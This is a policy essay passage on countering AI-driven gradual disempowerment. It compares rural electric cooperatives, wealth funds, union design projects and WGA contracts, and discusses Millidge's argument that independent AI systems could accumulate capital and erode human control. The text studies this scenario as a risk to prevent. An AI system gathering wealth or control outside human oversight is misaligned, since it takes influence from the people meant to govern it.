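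Some of the change might have come anyway. The share of farms with electricity tripled between 1925 and 1930, and it could have started rising again after the Depression. Kitchens and Fishback measured the loans' effects on the counties that received them, but did not estimate how many farms the companies would have reached by 1950 on their own.

The case also involved a good deal of engineering. The agency's engineers used stronger wire, which cut the number of poles per mile from 30 to about 18, and sent specialised crews along the roads one after another. By 1939 the average mile of line cost less than $825. At the old prices, many cooperatives could not have repaid their loans.

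### Could people own AI in the same way?

The electric cooperatives owned their lines but bought most of their power, which accounted for about 75% of their total payments. A supplier could have ruined them. If a cooperative couldn't get electricity for about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the agency would lend it the money to build a generating station. The agency rarely had to, and only about 3.7% of the loans went to such plants, but the offer gave cooperatives an alternative when they bargained with suppliers.

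A cooperative of bookkeepers that ran AI delegates for its members would be in much the same position. Its members could elect the managers and dismiss them for taking money from employers, but it would probably rent the underlying model from a large company. A public model, of the kind Schneier and Sanders want, could do for it what the generating station did for farmers. The public model would only have to be good enough that the cooperative could credibly threaten to switch to it, even if better models were available.

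The electric cooperatives repaid their loans from members' bills, which members paid with income from crops and milk. The agency turned down projects that could not support themselves. A cooperative whose members had lost their incomes to AI could not borrow on those terms, however well they ran it. It would need to own something that earned money without their work, such as computers or shares, and to acquire it while they still had wages to pledge. The members would also need political support. The farmers had votes, national organisations and allies in Congress, and by 1940, 23 states had passed the agency's model law allowing electric cooperatives to organise.

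In a public wealth fund, the state holds shares in companies and pays everybody a dividend, so the fund does not need members who can repay a loan. In the wage example, the dividend still supported the bookkeeper after her employer no longer needed her. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that governments could pay for a basic income out of AI wealth, and that with sufficiently strong AI the danger is not a lack of material comfort.

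Pooling the shares could also earn higher returns than giving each person a few. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell recounts Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that larger endowments did better. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. A national fund would have this advantage over millions of small accounts. But whoever appointed the fund's managers would also control a large part of the economy, so a country would have to decide who votes the shares as well as who receives the dividends.

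### Unions that design their own technology

Workers can also gain a say over technology they do not own. In the early 1980s, Nordic newspapers were replacing manual typesetting and layout with computers. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union responded by starting UTOPIA, a project to develop computer tools that would protect and improve skilled work. It ran from 1981 to 1985 with money from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, according to Bauhaus Dessau. Researchers and graphic workers together prototyped how page layout would be done in the future. *Designing Democracy*, a history of the project, links it to the labour movement's old hope of bringing democracy into industry.

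UTOPIA was a project to build tools, but a union had decided what the tools were for. The project also had unusually friendly partners. The Swedish state owned the company that supplied the technology, and one of the two newspapers involved was Social Democratic while the other belonged to its staff. A union facing an ordinary publisher and a private software company would have had much less influence over either.

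Researchers called this kind of union-led design the collective resource approach. Kraft and Bansler (1994), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, concluded that workers and unions in Scandinavia had not accepted it and that it had done little to change everyday work practices. They thought it even less likely to succeed in the United States, where the union movement was disintegrating.

Bansler and Kraft (1994) accused the unions' own approach of solutionism. They thought giving workers a better choice of tools was worthwhile, but called it "technocratic tinkering" because it did little about the pace of work or whether there would be any work at all. Critics now make a similar objection to AI delegates. The objection still applies when a union is involved if the employer can refuse everything the union wants.

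In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) want to revive the Scandinavian tradition for AI. They concede that training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, faces barriers of capital and scale that "no community-based process can realistically overcome". They concentrate on systems built on top of these models, where a profession's knowledge can shape the data and how the system behaves. Nurses might design a very good assistant this way, but the company that owned the underlying model could still change it or raise the price, much as Google changed the interface that ad blockers relied on.

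### What the screenwriters won, and what they won next

Hollywood's writers got further without designing anything. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology, as Vice reported in *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers then went on strike for nearly five months.

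The contract that ended the strike reduced what a studio could save by using AI, without banning it. Without the contract, a studio could have had software produce a rough screenplay and paid a writer the smaller fee for a rewrite. Under the terms summarised in the Writers Guild of America East's page *Artificial Intelligence*, the studio must treat her as the screenplay's first writer. It must tell her if any material it gives her came from AI, and it can't require her to use AI software. She can choose to use it if the studio consents.

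These terms protect a writer once a studio has hired her. They do not oblige it to commission a script.

The successor contract keeps all of them and runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Members ratified it in April 2026 with just over 90% in favour, according to the WGA (2026). The new provision requires a studio to notify the guild if it sells another company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence.

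The clause in the WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026) covers only licences to unaffiliated companies for systems open to the public, so it would not require a studio to report a system it trained for its own use. The meeting can cover "remuneration, if any", which leaves the studio free to offer none. A meeting was most of what the writers gained on AI in 2026, though they had refused to settle for meetings in 2023.

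That doesn't show that AI had already weakened them. The guild's summary of the deal (WGA, 2026) describes its health fund as a key focus of the talks, because the industry was shrinking and medical costs were rising fast. The guild secured a projected $321 million or more for the fund and gave up none of the AI terms it had gone on strike for. What happens in 2030 will be better evidence, because a strike will do studios little harm if they can make popular films without writers by then. American copyright law may help the writers for longer than their skill does, since it protects only work with a human author. A studio that wants to own its scripts therefore has a reason to employ people even if software writes just as well, at least until the law changes.

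### Steering what companies build

While a union contract covers one industry, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) for redirecting technology across the whole economy. They say companies can choose between machines that replace workers and machines that make workers more useful, and that workers have shared in the gains mainly when they were organised enough to influence this choice. One of their remedies is to stop taxing labour more heavily than the machines that replace it.

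Suppose the bookkeeper costs her employer 100, of which 20 is tax, and untaxed software would do the same work for 90. The employer saves 10 by replacing her, but without the tax she would cost only 80 and keep her job. Once the software costs 30, she loses her job with or without the tax. Tax reform can prevent automation that happens only because of the tax system, but it can't keep people employed once machines can do their work for much less.

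Acemoglu and Johnson have since developed their proposals with the labour economist David Autor. They favour AI that creates new tasks for people, and want governments to encourage it in health care and education, where the state pays for much of the work. This remedy might outlast the tax reform, because a government that pays for schools can require human teachers whatever software costs, as long as voters can make it do so.

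The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) favours confronting the AI industry over steering it. It calls for workers to organise against harmful uses of AI, and for firm rules requiring companies to show that their systems are safe before the public is exposed to them. Of the programmes considered here, it has one of the clearer answers to who would force a legislature to act, because it starts with unions and campaigns instead of a finished bill. But it was written about the companies that dominate AI today, and its main source of pressure is workers whom employers still need. That makes it harder to apply to gradual disempowerment, in which employers may stop needing those workers.

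### Laws and promises in 2026

In 2026, some American legislators chose binding rules, including compulsory audits in Illinois and a ban in California on firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. The main federal agreement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed this White House accord on internal controls, which also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported.

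The difference matters most when a company changes its mind. If a company that signed the accord decides its auditor is too expensive or too critical, breaking its word may embarrass it, but no judge can order it to let the auditor back in. Where a ban like California's is in force, it is legally binding, and an employee can cite it as well as the company's promise to the president.

Such a ban still has limits. An employer might comply by having a manager approve the software's recommendations, and a manager with hundreds to approve may not read them closely. The ban also governs only how the bookkeeper is dismissed, so it does not help her if her employer decides, after careful human thought, that software can do her job.

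### Does owning capital preserve power?

Remedies based on ownership assume that owners stay powerful. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that they may not. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been well placed to profit. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, and in many countries this happened without a revolution.

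Millidge's explanation begins with the new kinds of capital that industry created. Even a landowner who had bought a little of every existing business would have missed the new factories and railways, where most of the growth was. Investors have the same problem now because no index fund covers every start-up. Landowners could also set a farmer's rent to take nearly all of a field's yield, because they knew what the yield would be. They could not tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up their own capital in the same way, from gains that existing owners fail to capture.

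If even a small part of new wealth goes to independent AI systems, the loss to people compounds. Suppose people own everything at first. Each time the economy doubles, existing owners capture a fraction of the new wealth and independent AI systems get the rest. Those systems then count as existing owners in the next round, so each doubling multiplies people's share by (1 + the fraction existing owners capture) ÷ 2.

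| Part of new wealth that existing owners capture | People's share after 1 doubling | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 24% | 6% |

Millidge thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. The last row of the table is bad for human influence but not for living standards. After ten doublings the economy is about 1,000 times as large, so people's 6% share is worth more than 50 times everything they owned at the start. Millidge accepts that people could become very rich while losing control, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

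A reader replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong doubts that the aristocracy was ever a single class with a common interest. They also ask why a peaceful transfer of wealth to AI systems should trouble anyone who regards them much as we regard our children. Someone who takes that view has little need for empowerment tools or public ownership.

For everyone else, the best reply is that the wealth existing owners lose today goes to other people, such as the founders of new companies. It can go to AI systems only if they can own things or control them unsupervised, which depends partly on the law. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build agents that are accountable to no one, and he wants to prevent people from building them.

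That would not stop the leak from the public to a few founders. A wealth fund could prevent it by taking shares through a tax instead of buying them. If every company, old or new, had to give the fund a fifth of all the shares it issued, the fund would own a fifth of the corporate economy however many times it doubled. The fund's managers would not have to guess which companies would grow.

Millidge's last reason is harder to answer. Investors already have little control over their companies' managers, who know far more than the investors do. If AI ran a company, shareholders might understand almost nothing the company did. A fund might receive dividends on time for years while having no real influence over the companies that paid them.

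### A state that needs its citizens less

A dividend also makes people dependent on whoever pays it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a state living on AI profits no longer needs its citizens, redistribution would shift people's dependence from employers who no longer need them to a government that doesn't either. Public ownership could make this worse, because a government that owned the AI systems would not even depend on private companies for tax.

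The electrification programme suggests a partial answer, because the members owned the lines even though the government lent the money. By 1981 the agency had financed more than 1,000 separate electric systems, and in 2013 electric cooperatives still served over 42 million people. A government that turned against them would have had to take property from many organisations with lawyers and voting members, whereas it can cut a dividend in a single budget. On this reasoning, reformers should spread ownership of AI among cooperatives, cities and several independent funds, even if one national fund would earn more.

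Property rights need courts and police too. Rich companies have their own reasons to want them enforced, and they might object if a government began seizing cooperatives' computers, for fear of being next. But governments have often taken property from one group while protecting another's, even though they still needed people to keep them running. The reply shows how to make expropriation slower and more conspicuous, but not what would stop a government that had nothing to fear from the people whose property it took.

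Millidge is a little more hopeful here. He expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and thinks welfare states will probably redistribute much of the surplus. If so, there may be a period, of unknown length, in which people earn little but can still vote for lasting arrangements.

### Rival countries and captured regulators

Countries also compete for AI development. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes governments loosening their AI rules to promote innovation and geopolitical competitiveness, while companies warn that compliance costs will drive development abroad. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a dividend might lose the companies it meant to tax.

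How serious this is depends on the remedy. A company can train a model almost anywhere and move its profits even more easily. It cannot move Colorado's drivers or California's employees, so a law about how it treats them applies wherever its computers are. Farms could not move either, which is one reason the power companies had no effective response to the cooperatives. Rules tied to a place should therefore survive competition better than taxes on mobile profits, unless several large countries agree on the taxes. But those rules will survive only while companies want something from the people who live there.

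Capture is a risk even after a law passes. The power companies nearly became the main beneficiaries of rural electrification when they offered to take its entire first budget, and an administrator less stubborn than Cooke might have accepted. An AI fund would face similar offers from companies that already had the engineers and computers. Congress protected the electrification programme by writing the preference for non-profits into the statute, so Cooke's successors could not quietly drop it. The cooperatives also had members who wanted the lines built and would notice if the money went elsewhere.

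Cooke could refuse the companies with confidence partly because he and his staff had worked out for themselves what a mile of line should cost. Regulators of AI will often lack such independent information, and so will the managers of a public fund that holds shares in companies run largely by AI. The builders' tools could help both. An analysis engine like the one in Forethought's sketches could compare a company's claims about its costs with everything on the public record, letting a small agency check hundreds of companies instead of a few. A union could use the same software to estimate what a studio earns from licensing its members' scripts before it meets with the studio. The companies would have such tools too, and probably better ones, but an agency that can demand documents and withhold money can do more with a good estimate than a citizen can. Farmers could only read the figures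 Cooke published in 1933, while Cooke himself had $100 million to lend two years later.
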